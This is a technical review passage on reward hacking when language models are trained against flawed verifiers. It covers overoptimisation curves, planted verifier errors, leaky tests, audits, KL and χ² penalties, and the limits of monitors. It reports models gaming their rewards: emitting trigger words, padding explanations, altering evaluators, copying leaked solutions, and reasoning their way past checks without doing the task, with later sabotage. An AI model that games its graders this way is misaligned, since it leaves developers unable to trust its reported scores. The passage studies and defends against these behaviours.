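Experiments that train language models on flawed rewards usually report scores, not regret, but readers can estimate the quantities in the theory if an experiment reports both the true and the observed score. The difference between the two scores is the average error per output. If it stays above zero, total corruption grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Estimating the error-to-gap ratio ρ also requires a comparison policy. The best one available is usually the same model trained on correct rewards, which may be much worse than the best possible policy. If ρ counts errors on both models, it exceeds 1 exactly when the worse model scores higher under the flawed reward.

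### Overoptimisation curves

The first careful measurements used learned reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones. The observed reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

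R(d) = d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At e times that distance the whole gain is gone, if the formula holds that far.

Past the peak, a policy with a higher observed reward has a lower true one, so its error relative to the peak policy exceeds its gap. Gao and colleagues prove that if the observed reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising with the observed one, only more slowly. The fall therefore requires noise with a different distribution, or errors that depend on properties of the answer.

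The same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). What Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly was the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a bound for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

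σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n).

With p = 1, for example, the gain is at most 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 5.6σ for ten times as many. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once true reward reaches the ceiling, any further rise in observed reward is entirely error, so the corruption per output grows as long as optimisation keeps raising the observed score. The bound does not imply that true reward must then fall.

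### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The cleanest comparison of verifier error types is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check the answers exactly, and the experimenters deliberately added errors to the check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 256 answers per step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

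| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
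| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The error-to-gap ratio ρ roughly predicts this. With constant error rates, a policy that is right with probability t has an observed mean reward of FPR + J·t. If two policies' accuracies differ by Δ, their observed means differ by J·Δ, so ρ is 1 − J, which is 0.5 for both kinds of random error in the table.

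Total corruption still grows linearly. If a model is right 84% of the time and the verifier rejects half of its correct answers, 42% of its outputs get the wrong reward. At that rate, the run's 128,000 outputs would include about 54,000 wrong rewards, while √T is about 360. A regret bound that grows with total corruption therefore gives no useful guarantee here, yet Qwen lost only 1.5 points.

A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. In this case, the corruption per output falls during training because the policy can switch from an underrated way of answering to an equally accurate one.

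Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, which left little training signal. At Qwen's final accuracy, about 31% of outputs received a wrong reward. That is a smaller share than under random false negatives, but Qwen's final accuracy was 15 points lower.

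A plateau of this kind corresponds to a ratio ρ of about 1. The tolerant verifier would probably give nearly full marks to the cleanly trained model as well, so its scores cannot be used to tell which of the two is better. With "python", ρ is above 1. The collapsed Qwen model has an observed score of about 1 but is right 0.6% of the time. If the cleanly trained model rarely writes the word, its observed score is its accuracy of 0.856. The error is then 0.99 and the gap 0.85, so ρ is about 1.17.

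The experimenters also made the triggers unreliable, so that the verifier accepted a wrong answer containing "python" only some of the time. At 80%, ρ for Qwen falls to about 0.94, and at 50% to about 0.58. Both are below 1, and training collapsed in neither case. At 80%, Qwen first headed towards collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the clean run. At 50%, training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low "conditional advantage". The smaller error explains it better, because the conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards of the answers that contain the trigger and does not change when the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers.

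The pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the plateaus may overstate how much the models learned. Before training, Qwen already got 53.3% right when the experimenters sampled its answers less randomly, so some of the rise to 64.3% could reflect more predictable output.

### What comes with a trigger

If a trigger always works, every answer containing it earns 1, right or wrong. The accuracy of those answers then depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger, not on the reward. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary worked solution. The models produced "python" by writing text that looked like code and then making up its result.

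Conditional advantage measures this association before training. The experimenters scored the untrained model's answers with the correct verifier, computed each answer's advantage within its group, and averaged the advantages of the answers that contained the trigger. The average is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same question. The experimenters then trained OLMo against about 60 three-word triggers, with one run for each. Four of these runs show the main pattern.

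| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers that went with correct answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or fairly rare. Triggers that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, and tended to disappear if they were rare. With the trigger "reason step by", the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering.

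A bandit with one action for the trigger would miss the effect of frequency, because the trigger's observed mean reward is 1 however rare it is. The growth condition of Moya and colleagues explains this effect better. Learning from correct answers makes any phrase that accompanies wrong answers less likely, while false rewards make the trigger more likely in proportion to how often they occur. A rare trigger can therefore be suppressed before the model has learned to use it. In the extreme case, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error never occurred.

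The verifier's initial error rate predicts the outcome of training poorly. When the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the symmetric tolerance. Conditional advantage predicts the outcome better, but computing it requires the correct verifier, and a developer who had that could train on it directly.

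### An exactly computable true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can score whether the reasons given for an answer are right, which accuracy doesn't measure. A set of rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent according to ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it tries to use. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines a given decision. The true score rewards naming features that matter and penalises naming ones that don't.

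Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps from a starting score of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. With the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. They then used a verifier that checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations and in one example named eight features where three mattered. The true score fell to 0.667, while the verifier's score was 0.940. A second run ended at 0.639.

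If the policy stays at its final error of 0.273 per output, total corruption grows linearly. The gap to the exactly trained model is 0.204, so ρ would be about 1.34 if the verifier scored that model accurately. The verifier probably overrates that model too, which would lower ρ.

To predict such outcomes before training, Arunkumar and colleagues computed each verifier's selection error on a set of constructed explanations. This is the probability that the verifier gives a higher score to the worse of two explanations whose true scores differ, with a tie counting as half an error. Selection error resembles hackability as Skalse and colleagues define it, but measures how often the verifier ranks a pair in the wrong order rather than whether it ever does.

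| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

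The average size of a verifier's error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. At the end of its two runs, the verifier that lacked a rule scored explanations about 0.31 and 0.38 too low, roughly twice the error of the verifier that misread 15% of features. It did no measurable damage because it still ranked explanations almost correctly. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. This verifier's selection error comes from ties, and the true score hardly changed.

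Random misreading lowered the true score about as much as padding did, which goes against the usual finding that random errors only delay learning. The noise was heavy, since a 15% error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of outputs. The noisy verifier's own score ended low, at 0.515 and 0.346, so a developer would have noticed a problem, whereas the observed score with padding looked excellent.

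Arunkumar and colleagues summarise these runs with a formula that estimates a verifier's damage, defined as the shortfall in true score compared with exact training. The formula multiplies the selection error by the share of steps with anything to learn from, and by a constant of 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average or 0.77 for those that underrate them. They fitted the constants after the runs, and when they repeated the work with different software and hardware, the values fell to 0.565 and 0.175.

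The damage from padding was positive in all ten repeat runs, and larger than two standard errors in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the length of training did not explain why it was smaller. Starting competence mattered in one comparison, where the damage was 0.087 instead of 0.017 for a better-prepared version of another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. Damage is measured relative to training with an exact verifier, so a positive value does not prove that the true score fell during the run. The repeat runs are therefore good evidence that this verifier is worse than an exact one, but weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense.

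### Leaky tests without amplification

The verifiers in these experiments were deliberately flawed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the ordinary tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per problem. It trained one copy of each model on the original tests and another on the extra ones, using 250 problems, 400 steps and five seeds. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

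For the first model family, Qwen2.5-Coder, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share barely changed during training. An audit found that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the true error rate is below 15%. The others often failed because of faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. On new problems, the model trained on the extra tests led by only 0.2 percentage points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points.

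Total corruption grows linearly here as well, since a steady share of outputs earns undeserved reward. But the runs show no sign that the error favours a worse policy. The original tests would presumably overrate the better-trained model too, and an error common to both models cancels when training compares them. These results are compatible with the collapses in the arithmetic task.

Most importantly, the models had no evident trigger to learn, because each gap in these tests helps wrong programs pass on only one problem, as Li and colleagues suggested. On the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the tests seem to have selected existing mistakes rather than introduced new ones. When a correct program and an accepted wrong one appeared in the same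 group, both received the same advantage, so training did not directly favour the wrong one. However, in about 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training rewarded only wrong programs in those groups.

The length and size of the runs also limit what they can rule out. When the runs with the other two model families were continued to 800 steps, the statistical test was sensitive enough that slow growth is unlikely for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. The models were small, and nobody repeated the comparison on long tasks, where there may be more ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

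Results also depend on the model family, so a null result with one family is weak evidence about another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than EleutherAI expected, and Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen models did.

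### Error rates that move with the policy

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies covers a wider range of results. Random errors can have surprisingly little effect. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that error rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

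Errors that a policy can trigger did much more harm. When a language model acted as judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. When the only reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In a study where the policy could alter its own evaluator, one model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. If the altered evaluator accepts everything, the cheating policy gets an observed score of 1, which no honest policy can beat.

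True reward does not always fall when a model starts to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, true reward levelled off when cheating began in two models and dropped in two others. Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same work lists only two models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and true reward levelled off in both. In both accounts, some models kept what they had already learned, but their regret continued to grow.

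Most published error rates are measured on a fixed set of outputs, and Gupta and Joshi warn that these rates can be misleading once the policy changes. One verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Similarly, when a weak judge graded medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. In a run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the observed reward kept rising.

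For verifiers that compare answers with a trusted reference, Gupta and Joshi treat such a shift as a hypothesis. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measured it directly: under an unchanged rule, the false-positive rate for approximate answers rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. In the MBPP experiment, by contrast, the share of false positives stayed nearly constant. An audit before training seems informative about errors that the policy cannot produce at will, and least reliable for errors it can exploit. A corruption budget based on such an audit has the same weakness, because how quickly the budget runs out depends on the learner's later behaviour.

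The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Reports from developers

Developers who train larger models report that loopholes keep appearing. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments before training, but say the real test came once increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward. During the run they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some repaired broken tasks, and others closed loopholes, including places where the agents could find the reference answer.

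Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which often meant that a constant answer earned partial credit. They also reconstructed what the model had actually done to get the best scores in each environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in early runs and evaluations on software tasks, where models recovered solutions left in the environment instead of writing their own. The team removed the leaked material and isolated the test files.

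Even if developers close every loophole they find, total corruption can grow linearly if training keeps uncovering new ones at a steady rate. A count of fixes doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't include how often the policy used each loophole or whether discoveries became rarer. The count also isn't enough to estimate ρ, which requires the true score of the policies involved.

The developers' reports also give reason to doubt how well initial frequency predicts the risk in capable models. In the arithmetic experiments, a model could find a trigger only by chance. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by an AI safety institute, reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI models, during training, work out that they can pass a check without doing the task and decide to do so. The excerpts show that this happens, but not how often. A model that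 reasons about its tests may find an exploit that appears in none of the outputs a developer samples beforehand.

OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could turn unrelated loopholes in many environments into one learnable strategy. The small MBPP models showed no sign of this. There is some evidence that hacking spreads beyond the tasks that reward it. According to Zarov and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others found in 2025 that models which learned reward hacks in production coding environments later showed broader misalignment, including sabotage. Even an exact measurement of regret on the training tasks would not include the true reward lost through this broader misalignment.

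## What extra information or restraint can guarantee

Developers may search training logs for signs that a model is exploiting its verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that if the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, no method can guarantee finding the incorrect outputs that the verifier accepted. A guarantee requires either more information about which outputs are correct or a limit on how far training moves the policy.

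### One training record, two answer keys

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and that the record includes everything else about training, down to the gradients. Two runs can then have the same model, prompts, verifier and random seeds, even if every accepted response is correct in one run and some are hacks in the other. The model gives the same first response in both runs and the verifier returns the same verdict, so the update is the same. This holds at every later step too, so the two records are identical. An alarm for hacks based on this record therefore goes off exactly as often in the run without hacks as in the run with them.

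Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks doesn't help. Suppose we take the true answer key and swap the labels of all accepted responses, so that correct ones become hacks and hacks become correct. Both keys contain hacks and fit the record. Any label a monitor gives an accepted response is right under one key and wrong under the other, so the monitor's error probability is at least 1/2 under at least one key. The swap also rules out any guarantee of selective control, which means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that achieves this under one key makes correct responses less likely under the other, without making hacks less likely.

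In the bandit with an honest action and an exploit, the swap makes the true mean 0 for the honest action and 0.7 for the exploit. A learner that plays the exploit n times in 10,000 rounds loses 0.4n in the original world and 0.7·(10,000 − n) in the swapped one, so its regret is at least about 2,500 in one of them. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards also compares worlds that look the same, but it allows any error. Here the learner knows that there are no false negatives and still cannot do well in both worlds.

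These results concern guarantees that must hold for every answer key consistent with the verifier's verdicts. A reviewer who understands the task can rule out most of those keys, and so can often see that a program is wrong. Monitors can therefore work in practice, but only by using knowledge that the verifier's feedback does not supply.

### Judging one state from another

In a corrupt reward MDP, the learner can observe a state's reward only from that state, even if the sensor there is broken. Everitt and colleagues define decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state receives a reward observation about another, randomly chosen state. For example, the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

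Suppose at most k states give corrupt feedback. The learner can find all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, since at most k of the observations are wrong and the rest agree. The Bayesian agent that failed under ordinary feedback then has sublinear regret. However, the proof uses a random walk for exploration, and its bound on the learning time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for four actions, 100 states and expected travel times of up to 10 steps.

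*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the idea to actions. The learner takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples separately. Suppose playing the exploit now tampers with the tests, so that any program tested in that round passes. If the learner plays the exploit a fraction x of the time, feedback about the honest action averages 0.6·(1 − x) + x, and feedback about the exploit averages 0.2·(1 − x) + x. The honest action stays ahead by 0.4·(1 − x), because tampering raises the score of whichever action the learner asked about. This calculation assumes that the damage lasts only one round.

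Decoupling doesn't help if the tests are too weak. A test suite that misses an edge case will miss it wherever it runs, so a query about the exploit still returns 0.9. Everitt and colleagues note that their assumption suits sensory errors, which arise at the place of observation, and that mistaken human evaluations probably need a different analysis.

### Paying for true rewards

The learner could also audit some rounds to obtain their true rewards. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this option against an adversary that sees each action and can corrupt every unaudited reward. The learner audits every play while it compares the actions, then keeps playing the one that appears best and ignores all later rewards. It uses about Σ log T/Δ(a)² audits, and its regret is of order Σ log T/Δ(a), as in a bandit with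 correct rewards. Any method needs at least order log T audits to keep regret logarithmic.

With a gap of 0.4 and a million rounds, the constants from successive elimination give at most about 2,800 audits per action, or less than 0.6% of rounds in total. The result covers a permanent loophole as well as an attack because the learner never uses an unaudited reward, but this also means the tests contribute nothing to its decision. The method is practical with two actions but hopeless if every possible language model response counts as a separate action.

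If the number of audits is fixed at B and corruption is unlimited, regret is at least of order T·√(K/B) on some bandit, because B audits can't reliably detect differences in mean reward much smaller than √(K/B). For two actions, a million rounds and 10,000 audits, this bound is about 14,000, ignoring constants. If each audit counts as one unit of regret, the total of audits and regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

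### Correcting the update

Moya and colleagues use a model's shared parameters to apply information from each audit to more than one response. An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct. The learner uses these labels to estimate v, the gradient of the probability of hacks, and subtracts a multiple of v from the training update. This subtraction alone could also suppress correct responses, since the same parameters produce both hacks and correct responses.

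Their solution is to remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. With no false negatives, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack. If the correction leaves that sum alone and lowers the second term, it must raise the first by the same amount. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and v⊥ the part of v at right angles to g. With a correction of strength λ, the probability of hacks falls when

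λ·|v⊥|² > v·g,

where the right-hand side is the growth in hacks that ordinary training would cause. If v⊥ is zero, no λ is large enough.

Over a whole run, the hacked share h satisfies

h(t) ≤ h(0)·e^(−λct) + D/(4λc).

Here D is an upper limit on how fast ordinary training raises the log-odds of the hacked share, and c is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. With D = 0.3 and λc = 3, for example, the bound settles at 0.025. A hacked share that stays at 2.5% still adds regret at a constant rate. The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and that c stays above zero throughout. Partial coverage can be enough if the correction from the audited hacks also works against the unaudited ones.

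The language-model experiment used the digit-replacement task, in which ordinary GRPO had taught the model to copy a flawed hint. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
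| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 audits per run. The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final results. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the labels themselves.

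The conditions were favourable because a program supplied perfect labels, the model had already seen demonstrations of the correct method, and every accepted response had a chance of being audited. In a small bandit experiment with a fixed set of audited responses, the final probability of hacks remained high when the set contained few hacks.

### When the auditor can be fooled

Both audit guarantees assume accurate audits. Suppose instead that the auditor never marks a correct program as failed and recognises a failed exploit program with probability s. The learner audits at random and weights each result so that the average effect is the same as auditing everything. The exploit's observed mean is then 0.9 − 0.7s, which falls below the honest action's 0.6 once s exceeds 3/7. The honest action therefore ranks above the exploit even if the auditor misses half of the failures at random.

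Systematic misses are more serious. If one version of the exploit always gets past the auditor, its observed mean is still 0.9 and training can move the policy towards it. The tests and the auditor together are a stricter verifier, so the argument about two answer keys also applies to whatever both accept. As the policy changes, s may also fall below the value a developer measured before training, as happened with the weak judge that graded medical answers.

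Rare audits give a policy fewer chances to learn by trial and error what the auditor misses. They offer less protection against a model that can infer from the task description what an auditor is likely to check.

### Repairing a reward with preferences

People often find it easier to compare two attempts at a task than to score one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to repair a designer's reward function. In each round, the learner trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one based on simple rules. The learner then fits a correction to the reward for each transition. The fitting procedure keeps the correction close to zero if the original reward ranked a pair correctly. If the ranking was wrong, the procedure is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse attempt, because overstated rewards are the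 more common cause of hacking.

For one version of the method, they prove regret of order √T. The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The true return of an attempt is linear in d known features. An exploit that looks the same as honest work on all of these features cannot have a different true return.
- The probability that a person prefers one attempt is a logistic function of the difference in true return. People may make random mistakes, but they prefer the better attempt more than half of the time.
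- The learner knows a limit W on the length of the weight vector.
- It also knows a limit B on the length of the feature vectors.

The second assumption matters most for reward hacking. It excludes an exploit that reliably fools the people who make the comparisons, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct their mistake. (The methods for flipped labels allow some false preferences, but only up to a budget.)

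The bound depends on the limits B and W. With ten features, BW = 4 and known environment dynamics, its largest term is about 570·√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner can lose at most 8 per round, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 5,000 rounds. If the dynamics are unknown, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

The √T guarantee also requires the learner to compare other policies whenever comparing the trained policy with the reference would not be informative enough. Finding the best pair to compare is intractable in complex tasks, so the experiments left this step out and the regret bound does not cover them. A separate theorem for the method without this step shows that when the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, though its regret against the best policy could still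 be linear. This theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on the regret of each attempt, whereas the simulated preferences were noisy and based on return, yet Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that it covers their experiments.

In four simulated tasks, each run with three random seeds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference, and the method ended up matching or beating every alternative. In the insulin-dosing task, however, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The repair had probably corrected the reward errors that the policy had already encountered but left others that it reached with more training.

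### Limiting how much more likely an action becomes

Without better information, a developer can restrict how far the policy moves from a reference policy π₀. Suppose that no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, so π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every a. Then

Σ_a π(a)·|ε(a)| ≤ (1/q)·Σ_a π₀(a)·|ε(a)|.

The expected error is at most the reference's expected error divided by q, whatever the learner does within the limit. If the reference plays the exploit 1% of the time and q = 0.1, the exploit's share is at most 10% and the loss at most 0.04 per round. This loss is small, but regret is still linear in T, reaching up to 400 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,000 for always playing the exploit and 40 for the reference.

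The limit also makes auditing the reference before training more useful, because the reference stays fixed while the policy changes. If 300 random outputs from the reference contain no exploit, we can be about 95% confident that its exploit rate is below 1% and, with q = 0.1, that the trained policy's rate is below 10%. With 3,000 clean outputs, the bound on the trained policy's rate falls to 1%.

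A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016, samples from the top fraction q of the reference's actions, ranked by observed reward. If the only actions are an honest one and an exploit, it raises the exploit's share to the limit and gains nothing, so it needs honest actions that vary in quality. Suppose the reference makes a careful attempt 20% of the time (mean 0.8), makes an ordinary honest attempt 79% of the time (mean 0.6), and uses the exploit 1% of the time.

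| q | Exploit share | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 1% | 0.643 | 0.636 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.805 | 0.770 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.820 | 0.680 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.200 |

Moderate selection helps because careful attempts are much more common than exploits. Stricter selection keeps raising the observed reward but lowers the true reward, so the developer cannot use the observed reward to choose q.

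Everitt and colleagues analyse a version for environments where the agent can stay in any state. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. They assume that at most k of the n states are corrupt and that, for every p between 0 and 1, at least a fraction p of the states have a true reward of 1 − p or more. For example, at least a tenth must have a true reward of 0.9 or more. With the best threshold, the average regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/n))². For two corrupt states out of 100, this bound is about 0.26, while the regret of an agent that simply maximises observed reward can be 0.99.

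Random choice alone is not enough. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and every other action leads to the same corrupt state. A learner that sometimes picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas one that picks at random between the two states avoids it half the time. Similarly, a reference policy that chooses uniformly among all actions offers little protection if most of them lead to the exploit.

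### Penalising divergence

For language models, developers more often use a KL penalty. Moya and colleagues bound how much the probability of hacks can change under this penalty. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference, with penalty weight β and initial acceptance rate P₀, it can change by at most √((1 − P₀)/(2β)). In the running example, guaranteeing a change below 0.1 would take a β of about 20. The bound is loose. At β = 0.1 it guarantees nothing, even though the exploit's share at the optimum is only 17%.

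A KL penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, so it can preserve the reference policy's mistakes. It also adds only a small penalty for making very rare outputs common. Raising the exploit's share of outputs from 1% to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.14, and raising it from one in a million to 10% gives only 1.06. The χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability over the reference, is 0.82 for the first change and about 10,000 for the second.

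Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on χ². They assume that observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards under the reference. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference sometimes visits,

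(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r)·[(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

This follows from rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The observed reward is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. A new policy can therefore raise the remainder's mean by at most √χ². Any gain in observed reward beyond what the remainder can contribute must come from the true reward.

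This suggests maximising the observed return minus λ·√χ², with λ = σ̂·√(1 − r²). The penalty encourages the policy to stay close to the reference when the correlation is weak, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework.

In the running example, with a reference that uses the exploit 1% of the time, the correlation r between passing the tests and doing the task is about 0.986. Each additional percentage point of exploit use raises the observed reward by 0.003 and the penalty by about 0.008, so exploit use stays at 1%. But this protection depends on an accurate estimate of r. If the developer believed that r was 0.999, the penalty would be only about 0.002 per point, and the optimum would be to use the exploit every time. Such a mistake is easy to make, because an audit of 100 programs from the reference has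 about a 50% chance of finding no hacks, and the estimated correlation would then be 1.

The χ² in the theorem compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. Penalties on action probabilities alone can miss the cumulative effect of small changes. If a harmful action rises from 0.01% to 1% per step, the chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps goes from 1% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee in general. For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

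Their experiments show how much this matters in longer tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
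| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented a collapse in every task, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The table also shows every penalty at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the weight that gave the highest true reward in each case. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

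### Without a good reference policy

All of these limits depend on the reference policy. If it already uses the exploit 20% of the time, a limit with q = 0.1 allows the trained policy to use it every time. But if the reference solves the task only 0.1% of the time, the same limit keeps the trained policy's success rate at or below 1%, even when the verifier is perfect. This second problem is likely on new tasks that no existing model does well.

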